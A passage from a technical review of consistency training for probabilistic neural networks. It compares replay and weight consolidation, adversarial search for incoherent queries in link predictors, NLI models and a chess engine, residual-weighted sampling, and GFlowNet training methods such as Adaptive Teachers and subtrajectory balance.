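On the regression datasets, replay gave the most accurate results while storing only one of the ten subsets of each earlier dataset. Weight consolidation alone was only slightly better than training on simulations. A consolidation strength of 100 allowed noticeable forgetting on several datasets, and 1,000 worked best. When consolidation was combined with replay, a strength of 100,000 made it too hard for the network to adapt.

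On the air-travel data, with one country arriving at a time, replay worked well with seven or more stored countries and got worse with six or fewer. Adding weight consolidation kept the results better than training on simulations alone, even with two or three stored countries. The method groups countries by their estimated posteriors and stores one representative of each group, so even a small memory can cover different kinds of answer.

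Forgetting was not a noticeable problem in a third experiment, on eight real datasets of people's response times. In all eight, average accuracy was 90–95% and the average response time was 0.4–0.7 seconds. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner suggest that the datasets were similar enough for training on one to work for the others. Replay would require a hospital to keep old patient records, and privacy rules might forbid that, leaving weight consolidation as the only option.

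### Observations left out of the penalty

The air-travel experiments also give evidence about observations at which training never penalized inconsistency. Mishra and colleagues trained networks on 1,024 simulations with a penalty on 4, 8 or all 15 countries, but published only errors averaged over all 15. The last column below estimates the error on the seven countries left out of the eight-country run, assuming that the error on the other eight matched the average in the 15-country run.

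| Parameter | No penalty | 4 countries | 8 countries | 15 countries | Estimate for the 7 left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline change | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.006 | 0.068 |
| Effect of the previous change | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 | 0.105 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 | 0.130 |
| Effect of GDP per person | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.013 | 0.122 |
| Size of the noise (log) | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.170 | 0.011 | 0.352 |

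On this estimate, the penalty reduced the error on the left-out countries by 16–35% for the first three parameters and did not reduce it for the other two. The error on the penalized countries fell by more than 85% for every parameter. The comparison is rough, because the seven countries may have been harder than average to begin with. Even so, most of the improvement in the eight-country averages seems to come from the penalized countries.

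When Kucharský and colleagues applied the penalty to data from only 8 of the 15 countries, or 10 of the 17 people in the word test, the marginal likelihoods for the rest were more accurate than without the penalty but less accurate than those for the penalized group. In their artificial problems, accuracy similarly fell with distance from the penalized observations. A network penalized at observations centred on 5 was almost perfect there but had a small error at 8. In a comparison of two models, the penalty reduced but did not remove the bias when the shift in the data was doubled from 3 to 6.

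When the likelihood is known, penalizing inconsistency at real observations therefore makes the network's answers accurate at those observations, even when they fall outside the simulated range. Accuracy usually improves at other observations too, by an amount that depends on how much they resemble the penalized ones and how simple the true rule is. A designer who can penalize only a limited number of real observations should choose a varied set and compare the network with MCMC on some observations left out of the penalty.

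The user can also apply the penalty at an important new observation after it arrives. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner found that a network already trained on simulations gave accurate posteriors for the current dataset after further training on that dataset alone. Each such observation requires extra training, so the network loses some of its speed advantage over MCMC.

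## Searching for the most incoherent queries

A designer can look for the checks that the current network fails and train on those. One method searches for the largest residual it can find. Another samples at random but draws checks with larger residuals more often. Uniform sampling, by contrast, uses much of its computation on checks that the network already passes, and weighting toward expected use depends on a forecast that may be wrong.

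### What a worst-case objective would guarantee

The worst-case version of consistency training replaces the average squared residual with the largest one:

Loss(θ) = DataLoss(θ) + λ · max r(c; θ)²,

where the maximum is over all checks c. If no residual exceeds ε, the penalty in use is at most ε², whatever the users ask. The ratio R between use and training disappears from the bound, so the designer needs no forecast. A largest residual of 0.01 would also rule out a network that fails one check in a million by 10 log units, which an average penalty of 0.0001 does not.

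With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 294 billion swap checks, so it is difficult to find the one with the largest residual. A simple local search starts from a random check and tries all 38 possible single changes: flipping one of the two variables that the check swaps, or hiding, revealing or flipping one of the other 18. The search makes the change that raises the residual most, then repeats until no change raises it.

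A search may stop at a check that is worse than its neighbours but far from the worst overall, so the largest residual it finds is only a lower bound on the maximum. Finding a residual of 3 proves that the network is badly incoherent somewhere, but a search that finds nothing above 0.01 may have missed larger residuals.

### Adversarial sets

In *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors* (2017), Minervini, Demeester and colleagues trained networks to avoid the worst contradictions a search could find. Their networks fill in missing facts in a knowledge graph, a database of statements such as "a cat is a feline". Each network represents every entity, such as "cat", as a vector (a list of numbers) and scores each possible fact.

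The constraints are logical rules, not probability identities. For example, if X is a kind of Y and Y is a kind of Z, then X is a kind of Z. The inconsistency loss for this rule is

max(0, min(score of "X is a Y", score of "Y is a Z") − score of "X is a Z").

If the two premises score 0.9 and 0.7 and the conclusion scores 0.2, the loss is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The loss is zero whenever the conclusion scores at least as high as the lower-scoring premise. Like a residual, it depends on several answers at once, but it penalizes errors in only one direction.

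Training repeats three steps, for 100 rounds in all:

1. Choose random vectors for X, Y and Z.
2. Hold the network fixed and adjust the vectors, for one or ten steps, in the direction that most increases the inconsistency loss. Keep them within the range allowed for real entities.
3. Hold the vectors fixed and train the network, again for one or ten steps, on the data loss plus a weight times the inconsistency loss at those vectors.

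The search can find vectors that don't belong to any real entity. This makes it easier, because it can change the vectors gradually instead of jumping from "cat" to "dog". A search over masks and yes-or-no values does have to make jumps. Using vectors that don't belong to real entities also means that the network has to fix the rule in general, since it can't reduce the penalty by adjusting what it has learned about particular entities.

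For some simple rules, Minervini and colleagues found the exact maximum with algebra. In the DistMult model, the score of a fact is the sum over components k of wₖxₖyₖ, where w describes the relation and x and y describe the two entities. Suppose relation b implies relation r, as "is the capital of" implies "is located in". The violation is the sum of (bₖ − rₖ)xₖyₖ. If every xₖ and yₖ must lie between 0 and 1, the violation is largest when both are 1 wherever bₖ exceeds rₖ and 0 elsewhere. For example, if the differences bₖ − rₖ are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the maximum is 0.4. Driving this maximum to zero guarantees the rule for every entity, including entities absent from the training data.

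The main test used 9,738 entities and 122 relations from Freebase, a database of general facts. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, so a correct answer counts as 1 if the network ranks it first, 0.5 if second, and so on.

| Model and training | All test facts | Facts that follow from the rules | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult, no rules | 0.628 | 0.874 | 0.313 |
| DistMult, search | 0.675 | 0.948 | 0.330 |
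| DistMult, exact maximum | 0.669 | 0.933 | 0.337 |
| ComplEx, no rules | 0.641 | 0.887 | 0.329 |
| ComplEx, search | 0.698 | 0.984 | 0.338 |
| ComplEx, exact maximum | 0.680 | 0.954 | 0.339 |

Most of the gain was on facts that follow from the rules. The exact maximum gave slightly lower overall scores than the approximate search, so finding the worst violation was not essential. But on small artificial problems, training with the exact maximum took about a fifth as long as with the approximate search.

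The benefit also depended on how much evidence of the rules the training data already contained. On WordNet, a database of word meanings, the search made no significant difference when all the training data was used. When only 20% of the training facts that bear on the rules' conclusions were kept, it raised the score from 0.356 to 0.366. In artificial problems whose training facts gave no evidence of the rules, ComplEx's score for telling true facts from false ones doubled from 45.0 to 90.6 (out of 100) for symmetric relations. For a harder rule linking three different relations, it rose only from 39.1 to 40.3.

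The baseline had no inconsistency loss, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the search. KALE, an earlier method that applies the same Freebase rules to randomly chosen real entities, is the closest thing to a random-check baseline. It raised its base model's overall score from 0.480 to 0.523, or 9.0%, while adversarial sets raised DistMult's by 7.5% and ComplEx's by 8.9%. The comparison is rough because the base models differ, but it shows no clear advantage for searching, even though Minervini and colleagues argue that the network learns little from random entities because they often satisfy a rule already.

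### Searching among sentences

Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, applied the idea to networks that output probabilities. Given two sentences, the network estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradiction should be symmetric, so the inconsistency loss is the probability that sentence 1 contradicts sentence 2 minus the probability that 2 contradicts 1, or zero if the difference is negative. Before the extra training, when three networks predicted that one training sentence contradicted another, they did not predict the reverse in 10%, 17% and 46% of cases.

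Because sentences are discrete, the search takes sentences from the training set or a language model and edits them by changing a word, deleting a phrase or inserting a phrase from another sentence. It looks for edits that increase the inconsistency loss while keeping the sentences reasonably likely under a language model. Training then adds the loss on the resulting sentences to the ordinary data loss.

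Minervini and Riedel tested the result on the 1,000 test pairs where each original network was most inconsistent, including every pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after adversarial training.

| Network | Ordinary test | DAM's hardest pairs | ESIM's hardest pairs | cBiLSTM's hardest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 86.3 → 86.4 | 51.7 → 79.4 | 60.9 → 70.1 | 75.3 → 86.0 |
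| ESIM | 87.3 → 87.6 | 76.9 → 85.1 | 60.8 → 73.3 | 82.1 → 88.5 |
| cBiLSTM | 81.0 → 81.1 | 61.8 → 78.7 | 53.7 → 65.4 | 53.2 → 83.6 |

The large gains on a network's own hardest pairs come partly from how the pairs were selected. They were chosen because the original network made contradictory predictions on them, so almost any change to the network would help. Even without the extra training, ESIM scored 25 points higher than DAM on the pairs hardest for DAM. Gains on pairs that were hard for a different network are better evidence that the training works, and they range from 6 to 17 points.

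The penalty removed many contradictions and hardly changed accuracy on the ordinary test. Here too, the comparison was with networks trained without an inconsistency loss, so it doesn't show whether penalizing random pairs would have worked as well.

### Finding rare failures in a chess engine

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) compared a search with random sampling, but only for finding failures. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a position with no pawns and no castling rights doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same.

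They generated random positions of this kind and measured the largest difference in rating among the rotated and mirrored versions of each. They also searched for positions with large differences using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the candidates that score best.

| Difference in rating | Random positions | Genetic algorithm, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
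| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

Fluri and colleagues report that the search found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. That is the ratio for differences above 0.75 in the first run, and the rounded figures for the second run suggest a ratio of about 20. But the search was better only at finding severe failures. It found fewer small differences than random sampling did because it concentrated on a small, very inconsistent part of the space.

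A random audit can miss these severe failures because they are rare. But a search can't replace the audit, because the share of failures among the positions it selects doesn't measure how often failures occur in use.

Fluri and colleagues' experiment shows that a search can find severe contradictions efficiently. They did not train Leela on those contradictions, so the experiment does not show that penalizing them makes the rest of the network more coherent.

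Another test used a signal inside the network, instead of a search, to choose the checks. A language model read the facts of legal cases and predicted whether there had been a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact changed the prediction only when the predicted probability was already close to 50%, but rewording the fact the model gave the most weight changed half of its "no violation" predictions.

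### Sampling in proportion to the residual

A milder policy than penalizing only the worst check is to draw each check with probability proportional to its squared residual, then take an ordinary training step on it. The gradient of r² is 2r∇r, where ∇r is the gradient of the residual with respect to the network's weights. Averaged over the draws, the gradient is

Σ (r²/Σr²) · 2r∇r = (Σ 2r³∇r)/Σr².

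Since the gradient of r⁴ is 4r³∇r, the result is the gradient of Σr⁴, divided by 2Σr². The division changes only the length of the step, so training reduces Σr⁴ on average, even though each step uses a squared residual.

Drawing each check with probability proportional to the size of its residual, |r|, reduces the sum of |r|^3 instead. In general, drawing in proportion to |r|^a reduces the sum of |r|^(a+2). As a increases, the largest residual dominates the sum more, and in the limit training responds only to the check with that residual.

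Suppose a small network is subject to ten checks, and training can change only one number, t. Nine of the checks have residual t, and the tenth has residual 1 − t.

| How training draws checks | Nine residuals | Tenth residual | Mean squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| In proportion to the residual | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.113 |
| In proportion to the squared residual | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.140 |
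| Worst check only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

Each row reduces the worst residual but raises the average. Uniform sampling is best if all ten checks are equally likely in use, but someone who mainly asks queries involving the tenth would prefer the last row. Importance weights can undo the change in objective, as described earlier, but they remove the extra protection for the worst checks.

Physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations, involve a similar choice. Their penalty averages the squared residual, which measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation, over sampled points in space and time. Drawing more points where the residual is large changes the objective in the same way. The analogy is imperfect because nearby points usually have similar residuals, so a few can identify a whole region where the network is failing, whereas revealing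 one more fact in a swap check can change its residual abruptly.

### Prioritized replay and its blind spot

Sampling in exact proportion to the residuals would require computing all of them. Prioritized replay, a method from reinforcement learning, avoids this by keeping a buffer of items already used in training, each with its most recent loss, and sampling those with high losses more often. The stored losses are only approximate because the network keeps changing after they are recorded.

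*Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) points out that replay can't help with an item until training has visited it. For a conditional estimator with many variables, this excludes almost all checks. A run as long as Strauss and Oliva's longest, with one swap check per record, would visit at most 0.28% of the distinct checks on 20 yes-or-no variables. The rest could never enter the buffer, however large their residuals. For example, replay would miss a rare disease that never came up in the random draws.

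Kim and colleagues train a second network to propose items with high losses, including items not yet seen in training. They do this for GFlowNets, which are networks that build objects step by step. Their results are relevant here because one kind of GFlowNet loss can be the same as a product-rule penalty.

### When detailed balance is the product rule

The condition in question is detailed balance. It compares the two directions of a single step, from a partial object s to a more complete one, s′:

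F(s) · P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) · P_B(s | s′).

F(s), the flow through s, is the amount of probability that passes through s on the way to finished objects. P_F is the probability of taking this step when building the object, and P_B is the probability of undoing it when taking the object apart. *Trajectory balance* (2022) describes how a single network can supply all three. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) shows that summing the condition over every step into s′ gives a flow balance, in which the total flow into s′ equals the flow through it.

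Liu and colleagues discuss the connection between GFlowNets and their marginalization models, in which one network supplies the marginal probability M(S) and another the conditional Q(i | S). The two conditions coincide when every ordering of the variables is equally likely:

1. Let a partial object be an assignment of values to k of the N variables. To build it further, pick one of the N − k unknown variables with equal probability and draw its value from Q. Then P_F = Q(i | S)/(N − k).
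2. To take an object apart, remove one of its known variables with equal probability. The larger assignment has k + 1 known variables, so P_B = 1/(k + 1).
3. In a random ordering, the first k variables are exactly those in S with probability 1/C(N, k), where C(N, k) is the number of subsets of size k. The flow through the partial object is therefore F(s) = M(S)/C(N, k).
4. Substitute these into detailed balance. The left side becomes M(S) · Q(i | S) divided by C(N, k)(N − k), and the right side becomes M(S, i) divided by C(N, k + 1)(k + 1). Both divisors equal N!/(k!(N − k − 1)!), so they cancel.

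This leaves the product rule, M(S) · Q(i | S) = M(S, i). The squared log ratio of its two sides is the squared residual that marginalization models penalize. If there is only one ordering, no disagreement between orderings is possible. Each partial object then has a single predecessor and the steps form a tree, which *Particle GFlowNets* (2026) calls the autoregressive case.

The proof covers the conditions the networks must satisfy, not how hard they are to train. GFlowNets usually have no data, so training has to include finding the objects with high rewards, whereas a conditional estimator is trained on real records that indicate where most of the probability lies. Searching may therefore help a GFlowNet more than it would help a doctor's network.

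### Adaptive Teachers

Kim and colleagues call the GFlowNet that they want to train the Student and the one that proposes training items the Teacher. Most of their experiments use trajectory balance, which compares a whole construction path forward and backward. The log ratio for a path, δ, is the sum of the log ratios of its steps. The Teacher learns to sample each finished object x in proportion to its own reward, which, leaving out an average over the paths that lead to x, is

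(ε + w · δ²) · R(x)^α.

R(x) is the Student's reward for x, and ε is a small constant. The weight w is 20 if the Student samples x too rarely and 1 if it samples x too often. The exponent α sets how strongly the Teacher's sampling favors objects with high rewards. If ε and α were zero and the weights were equal, the Teacher would sample in proportion to the squared log ratio, which is the policy that reduces fourth powers. When the Student is perfect, δ is zero everywhere and the Teacher samples in proportion to R(x)^α, which is uniform over all objects if α is zero.

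The Student always trains on a mix of the Teacher's samples and its own. In the grid experiments, half of its training batches came from the Teacher and half from the Student. In experiments with molecules, DNA and RNA, the ratio of Student to Teacher to replay buffer samples was 2:1:3.

The grid experiments test whether the Student finds all the high-reward regions. The Student starts in one corner, moves one step at a time and can stop at any point. The best points, called modes, have a reward of about 2. Points with a reward of 0.00001 surround them, and a decoy region in the middle has a reward of 0.1. The table compares training with the Teacher to ordinary training on the Student's own samples and to two kinds of replay. "Distance" is the average gap between a point's target probability and how often the Student sampled it, on a different scale for each grid.

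| Training items | 128 × 128 grid: modes found (of 676) | Distance | 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 grid: modes found (of 1,296) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own samples | 645.4 | 2.20 | 16.6 | 1.635 |
| Replay favouring high rewards | 676.0 | 4.54 | 120.4 | 1.648 |
| Replay favouring high losses | 669.0 | 4.88 | 46.6 | 1.639 |
| Teacher | 676.0 | 2.13 | 246.6 | 1.634 |

On the larger grid, the Teacher found about five times as many modes as loss-based replay and 15 times as many as ordinary training. It still missed four fifths of the modes, and its overall distance from the target was almost the same as with ordinary training.

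On the smaller grid, loss-based replay found more modes than ordinary training but matched the target less than half as well, despite twice as many training steps. Kim and colleagues attribute the worse match to the buffer making the Student's task harder. The shift toward fourth powers may also contribute, since it prioritizes reducing a few large errors over many small ones. A method that rewards the Student for visiting unfamiliar points matched the target best on this grid, with a distance of 1.66.

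A smaller set of experiments used detailed balance, which is more similar to a product-rule penalty. On the larger grid, the Teacher found 345.2 modes, compared with 17.2 for loss-based replay and 6.8 for ordinary training. But on the 128 × 128 grid, ordinary training already worked well, finding 644.0 modes, and prioritizing individual steps by their losses through replay reduced this to 316.6.

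Replay did better on a continuous distribution with 25 separate peaks. On a measure that is ideally 0 and grows when the sampler misses peaks, ordinary training scored 18.3, loss-based replay 1.8 and the Teacher 0.12. On all four biological and chemical tasks, the Student found more modes with the Teacher than with ordinary training. Kim and colleagues warn that in much larger spaces the Teacher could itself concentrate on a few high-loss regions and miss the rest.

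### Loss-guided agents

Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, use a simpler reward for the second network. They trace the general idea to *GFlowNet Foundations*, which briefly suggests a second GFlowNet that looks for high losses. Their reward adds the main network's loss to the original reward:

R + λ · loss.

Here λ only balances the two parts. The original reward gives the second network a stable target while the loss changes, and the main network trains on samples from both networks.

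A chain of 100 states illustrates the problem. The sampler can stop or move on at each state, and the reward is 101 at the first and last states and 1 at all the others. A new sampler that stops half the time at each state would almost never reach the end, and training on the large reward at the start makes it stop there even more often. With ordinary training, the sampler took about 190,000 attempts to discover the last state.

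The simpler reward and Adaptive Teachers performed about equally on three two-dimensional grids. The simpler reward gave slightly smaller errors, such as 0.83 versus 0.92 on the largest grid, but the differences were well within the variation between runs. Malek and colleagues found their simpler reward less sensitive to its settings.

In a harder test, the sampler had to write balanced sequences of opening and closing brackets. The score is the number of different valid, full-length sequences among 16,000 samples. Sibling-augmented GFlowNets, the third method, also use a second network, but to find novel samples rather than ones with high losses.

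| Sequence length | Ordinary training | Sibling-augmented | Loss-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23 | 473 | 1,425 |
| 24 | 15,309 | 7,387 | 7,770 |
| 32 | 23 | 4,392 | 7,805 |
| 40 | 89 | 102 | 7,746 |
| 48 | 54 | 35 | 7,553 |

The loss-guided method was far better at four of the five lengths. At length 16, it found almost all of the 1,430 valid sequences. But at length 24, ordinary training found about twice as many as the loss-guided method, and Malek and colleagues don't explain why. The loss-guided counts for the longer sequences are all just below 8,000, which is half of the 16,000 samples. This may be because only half of the samples came from the main network, which would make the comparison at length 24 unfair to the loss-guided method.

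They suggest that following the loss works better than looking for novelty because networks generalize. A sequence can be new to the network and still have a low loss if the network has already learned the pattern from other sequences. Training on it would then add little. The same applies to consistency checks. A swap check that was never sampled in training may need no correction, and its residual shows whether it needs any.

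### Keeping the search among plausible queries

A search for large residuals tends to find queries that users don't care about. The data loss keeps the network's answers roughly right on realistic records, so the largest contradictions are likely to be on unrealistic ones. For the doctor's network, the check with the largest residual might concern a six-year-old patient who has retired from work. If the known facts are impossible, the query has no correct answer, but penalizing it still uses some of the network's limited capacity.

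Minervini and Riedel restrict the search to sentences with low perplexity under a language model, which removes most ungrammatical sentences but not all strange ones. In one example, the search changed "A school is hosting an event" to "A dog is hosting an event", which raised the inconsistency loss from 0.01 to 0.63. Few users would ask about such a sentence, but contradiction should still be symmetric for it, so correcting the network on it could also help with ordinary sentences.

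The chess search had a stricter limit, since the rules of the game define what counts as a position. Even so, it covered only positions without pawns. Fluri and colleagues note that these are rare in games between masters, so a valid check can still be irrelevant to most users.

Kim and colleagues used the exponent α as a softer limit, because a higher α steers the Teacher toward objects with high rewards. The best setting depended on the problem. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of modes found on the largest grid from 246.6 to 85.6, but the same change gave significantly better results on a DNA design task. On the continuous distributions, they also set a hard limit, training the Teacher only on samples whose reward was above the 90th percentile for an untrained Student.

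When searching for a conditional estimator's most incoherent queries, a designer could exclude those whose known facts are too improbable. A marginalization model gives the probability of the known facts, M(S), in a single pass. A fixed cutoff on M(S) would work poorly because probabilities shrink as the number of known facts grows. With 20 yes-or-no variables, the average complete assignment has a probability of about one in a million, so a cutoff at that level would exclude many ordinary patients with complete records. A cutoff on the average log probability per known fact would avoid this problem, just as perplexity does by averaging over the length of a text.

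Two problems would remain. The estimate of M(S) comes from the network under test, so if the network wrongly assigns zero probability to a combination of facts, the search will never reach it. The limit could also exclude the rare and fatal disease, which is one of the main reasons to search.

Another option is to draw checks from p, the distribution of checks expected in use, and favor those with large residuals for training. For example, the designer might draw a pool of 100 checks, compute all their residuals and keep ten, chosen with probability proportional to r². With a large pool, training then reduces the sum of p(c) · r(c)⁴. Checks with zero probability under p get no weight, however large their residuals are, and among the others the worst contradictions get the most training. Like replay, this method can't find a failure that the random draws miss, so it suits failures that are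 uncommon in use but not extremely rare.

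## Compute cost and training stability

With a fixed amount of compute, a designer can train on many checks that each take little compute, or on fewer, more carefully chosen ones. Compute is naturally measured in evaluations, where one evaluation is one run of a network on one input. Training on an answer takes about three evaluations' worth of compute, one to run the network and roughly two to compute the gradient.

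### What a check costs

A swap check needs four answers, but it takes three evaluations if the network predicts every hidden variable at once, because Q(i | S) and Q(j | S) come from the same input. If the data loss already uses the mask S for that record, the check adds two evaluations, one with i revealed and one with j revealed.

| Check (N variables, K possible values each) | Evaluations |
|---|---|
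| Swap check | 3 |
| Product rule, with separate marginal and conditional networks | 3 |
| Sum rule | K for the sum, plus 1 for the total |
| Marginal network against a full chain of conditionals | N + 1 |
| Two orderings of all the variables | about 2N |

For yes-or-no variables, the sum rule takes no more compute than the product rule, covers both values at once and needs no conditional network. For variables with many possible values, as in colour images, it takes far more compute.

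Shortcuts can speed up long checks, but they change what training measures. Liu and colleagues computed the probability of 300-character texts by predicting several characters at a time. Using 20 steps instead of 300 cut the time from 350 seconds to 23, and the results tracked the reference probabilities about equally well (correlations of 0.970 and 0.966). This shortcut treats characters predicted together as independent, so a residual computed this way would mix the error from that assumption with real incoherence.

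To save compute, one can evaluate a single randomly chosen step of the chain and multiply its log probability by N. This estimate is right on average but very noisy. On the 10-by-10 grid of magnetic spins, a model trained with it needed 24.84 bits per spin, far worse than the 1.00 of random guessing. Noise also biases squared residuals. If a residual r is estimated with noise of variance v, its square averages r² + v, so training can lower the penalty by reducing the noise without making the answers more coherent.

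### One budget, four policies

Suppose the consistency penalty has a budget of nine million units of compute. Training on a swap check takes nine units, so uniform sampling allows a million checks. Sampling from a forecast allows just as many, because drawing a mask doesn't involve the network. Reweighting uniform draws instead takes the same compute, but uneven weights make the average noisier.

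Choosing checks by their residuals takes more compute, because the network has to evaluate checks that training then discards. Scoring a pool of 100 checks takes 300 units, and training on ten of them takes another 90. The local search described earlier, which tries 38 changes per round on 20 yes-or-no variables, takes far more. If it makes five improving moves and then finds no more, it has evaluated 229 checks to produce one.

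The last column of the table assumes that the network fails on one class of checks, such as those about a rare disease, and that this class makes up one in 100,000 uniform draws.

| Policy | Units per trained check | Checks trained | Trained checks in the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 9 | 1,000,000 | about 10 |
| Forecast that gives the class 1% | 9 | 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
| Best ten from each pool of 100 | 39 | 231,000 | at most about 23 |
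| Local search | 696 | 12,900 | 0 to 12,900 |

A correct forecast produces by far the most checks in this class for the compute used, but a forecast that omits the class would produce none. The pool helps little because it can only select from the random draws. The local search beats uniform sampling on this class if more than about one search in 1,300 ends in it. For a class that makes up 1% of uniform draws, more than three quarters of the searches would have to end in it. Searching therefore makes sense for rare failures but usually wastes compute on common ones.

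A second network that proposes checks spreads the computation spent on searching over many proposals, but it needs training too. To compare GFlowNet methods fairly, *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) counted updates to both networks. On three of its tasks, methods with a second network got 1,300 rounds of training and methods with one network got 2,600. Kim and colleagues say their Teacher may not be worth using when the target has a single peak or needs little exploration. They also found that estimating the Student's error on an object from one construction path, which takes less computation, worked about as well as averaging over ten. On the 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 grid, training found 247 modes with one path and 239 with ten.

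### Short checks and long checks

Short checks pass corrections along slowly. *Trajectory balance* compares them to temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the estimated value of one state toward the estimate for the next. If a GFlowNet finds a high reward at the end of a path, a single-step check can correct only the step just before the reward, and further checks must move the correction back one step at a time.

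Suppose a path has 20 steps, each with its own entry in a lookup table, and training checks one randomly chosen step at a time. Even if each useful check passed the full correction back one step, the correction would take about 20 × 20 = 400 draws to reach the start. A check on the complete path adjusts all 20 steps at once. Neural networks are faster than the lookup table with single-step checks because the steps share weights, so correcting one can immediately change the others.

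A longer check makes the gradient noisier. If each step adds an independent error of about 0.3, a single-step residual is typically 0.3, but a 20-step residual is about 0.3 × √20, or 1.3. Training then gives all 20 steps a push of that size, including those that were already right.

Slow corrections matter more for some estimators than for others. In a conditional network trained on records, the data loss corrects every answer directly, so corrections don't have to spread from one query to another. The marginal network in a marginalization model has no data loss to correct it directly in its second training stage. Its only known value is a probability of 1 when no variables are given, and a complete CIFAR-10 image is 3,072 single-step checks away from that.

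*Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability* (Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, 2022) proposed a compromise called subtrajectory balance. It checks every stretch of a path and gives a stretch of k steps a weight proportional to ρ^k. Almost all the weight goes to single steps when ρ is close to zero, and to the complete path when ρ is very large.

Checking all 210 stretches in a 20-step path takes little compute. Once the networks have evaluated the path's 21 partial objects, computing the residuals requires only addition. A marginalization model could check every stretch of one ordering of 20 variables with 41 evaluations. The 210 checks overlap heavily, so they provide much less information than 210 independent draws. A network with only conditional outputs could not use this method, because each check needs a marginal probability at both ends of the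 stretch.

Madan and colleagues measured gradient noise by training a lookup table on an 8-by-8 grid and comparing small-batch gradients with the gradient from 1,024 paths. Single-step gradients agreed best with their own large-batch average, complete-path gradients agreed worst, and subtrajectory balance was in between. Partway through training, the small-batch subtrajectory balance gradient agreed better with the large-batch complete-path gradient than the small-batch complete-path gradient did. Subtrajectory balance introduces some bias, but in this case the reduction in noise outweighed it.

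The next table shows their protein design results, averaged over three runs. Reward is the mean for the best 100 sequences, and diversity is the average number of edits between two of them.

| Task | Measure | Single steps | Complete paths | Subtrajectory balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobial peptides, up to 60 amino acids | Reward | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| | Diversity | 12.6 | 31.4 | 42.2 |
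| Fluorescent proteins, 237 amino acids | Reward | 0.30 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| | Diversity | 190.2 | 204.3 | 204.4 |

Single-step checks did worst on both tasks, and the reward differences were larger for the longer sequences. But these scores measure how well a sampler finds good sequences, not how coherent its probabilities are. Both tasks also build sequences from left to right, so they have no disagreement between orderings to correct.

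### Joint training, two-stage training and the penalty weight

The most direct way to train a marginalization model is to maximize the marginal network's probability for each complete record while penalizing inconsistency. Liu and colleagues found that this made training slow and unstable. The network's design doesn't force its probabilities to sum to one, so training can raise the likelihood without limit by inflating them. Only the penalty counteracts this.

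A short calculation shows how much inflation to expect. Suppose the conditionals are correct and the marginal with nothing given stays at 1. The network can overstate the log probability of every complete record by c if it overshoots by c/N at each of the N steps. This changes the loss by

−c + λ(c/N)²,

which is lowest at c = N²/(2λ). With 20 variables and λ = 1, the network would overstate each log probability by 200. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take λ = 2,000.

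Liu and colleagues' 32-bit checkerboard experiment fits this pattern. The formula gives an error of about 5 for λ = 100 and 0.05 for λ = 10,000. In the experiment, the estimated marginals were off by a constant at λ = 100 and matched the true values at λ = 10,000. The constant did not harm the generated samples, because it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, but it would mislead a user who needs the probability itself.

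Putting the likelihood on the conditional network solves the problem, because that network's output layer makes each set of probabilities sum to one. The designer can then train both networks together or in two stages, fitting the conditionals first and then the marginals. On black-and-white MNIST digits, two-stage training converged in 20 passes through the data and joint training in 80. Liu and colleagues explain that joint training wastes effort fitting the marginals to conditionals that are still changing. If the 20 passes cover only the second stage, the total saving is less than fourfold. Two-stage training also used less memory, since each step needs the gradient of only one network.

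Two-stage training also removes the need to choose λ but leaves contradictions within the conditional network in place. To correct those, a designer has to train the networks jointly or alternate between them. Niu, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training*, alternate for GFlowNets. They hold the sampling policy fixed while they train an evaluator to measure how far the policy is from its target, then use the evaluator to improve the policy, with the same batch of paths for both updates. They prove that for any fixed policy, only the correct evaluator satisfies all their balance conditions, so each round has a well-defined goal.

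In joint training on MNIST, small values of λ led to faster convergence and better results, while large values hurt the fit. When Liu and colleagues trained on the spin grid using a formula instead of data, a wide range of small values worked about equally well. They suggest that with a small λ, the networks fit the target first, and then only the penalty is left to reduce. Their optimizer, Adam, scales its steps to the typical size of the gradient, so the value of λ then hardly matters. With a large λ, the networks become consistent first and have little freedom left to fit the target.

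A large λ can also make training unstable. If plain gradient descent adjusts the four log probabilities in a swap check directly, a step size above 1/(4λ) makes each update overshoot by more than the last. Raising λ from 1 to 100 therefore requires steps 100 times smaller, which also slows progress on the data loss. With a bounded likelihood, it makes sense to start with a small λ and raise it only while accuracy on held-out records stays acceptable. The inflated likelihood needed a λ in the thousands because only the penalty limited it.

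### When one answer is the target for another

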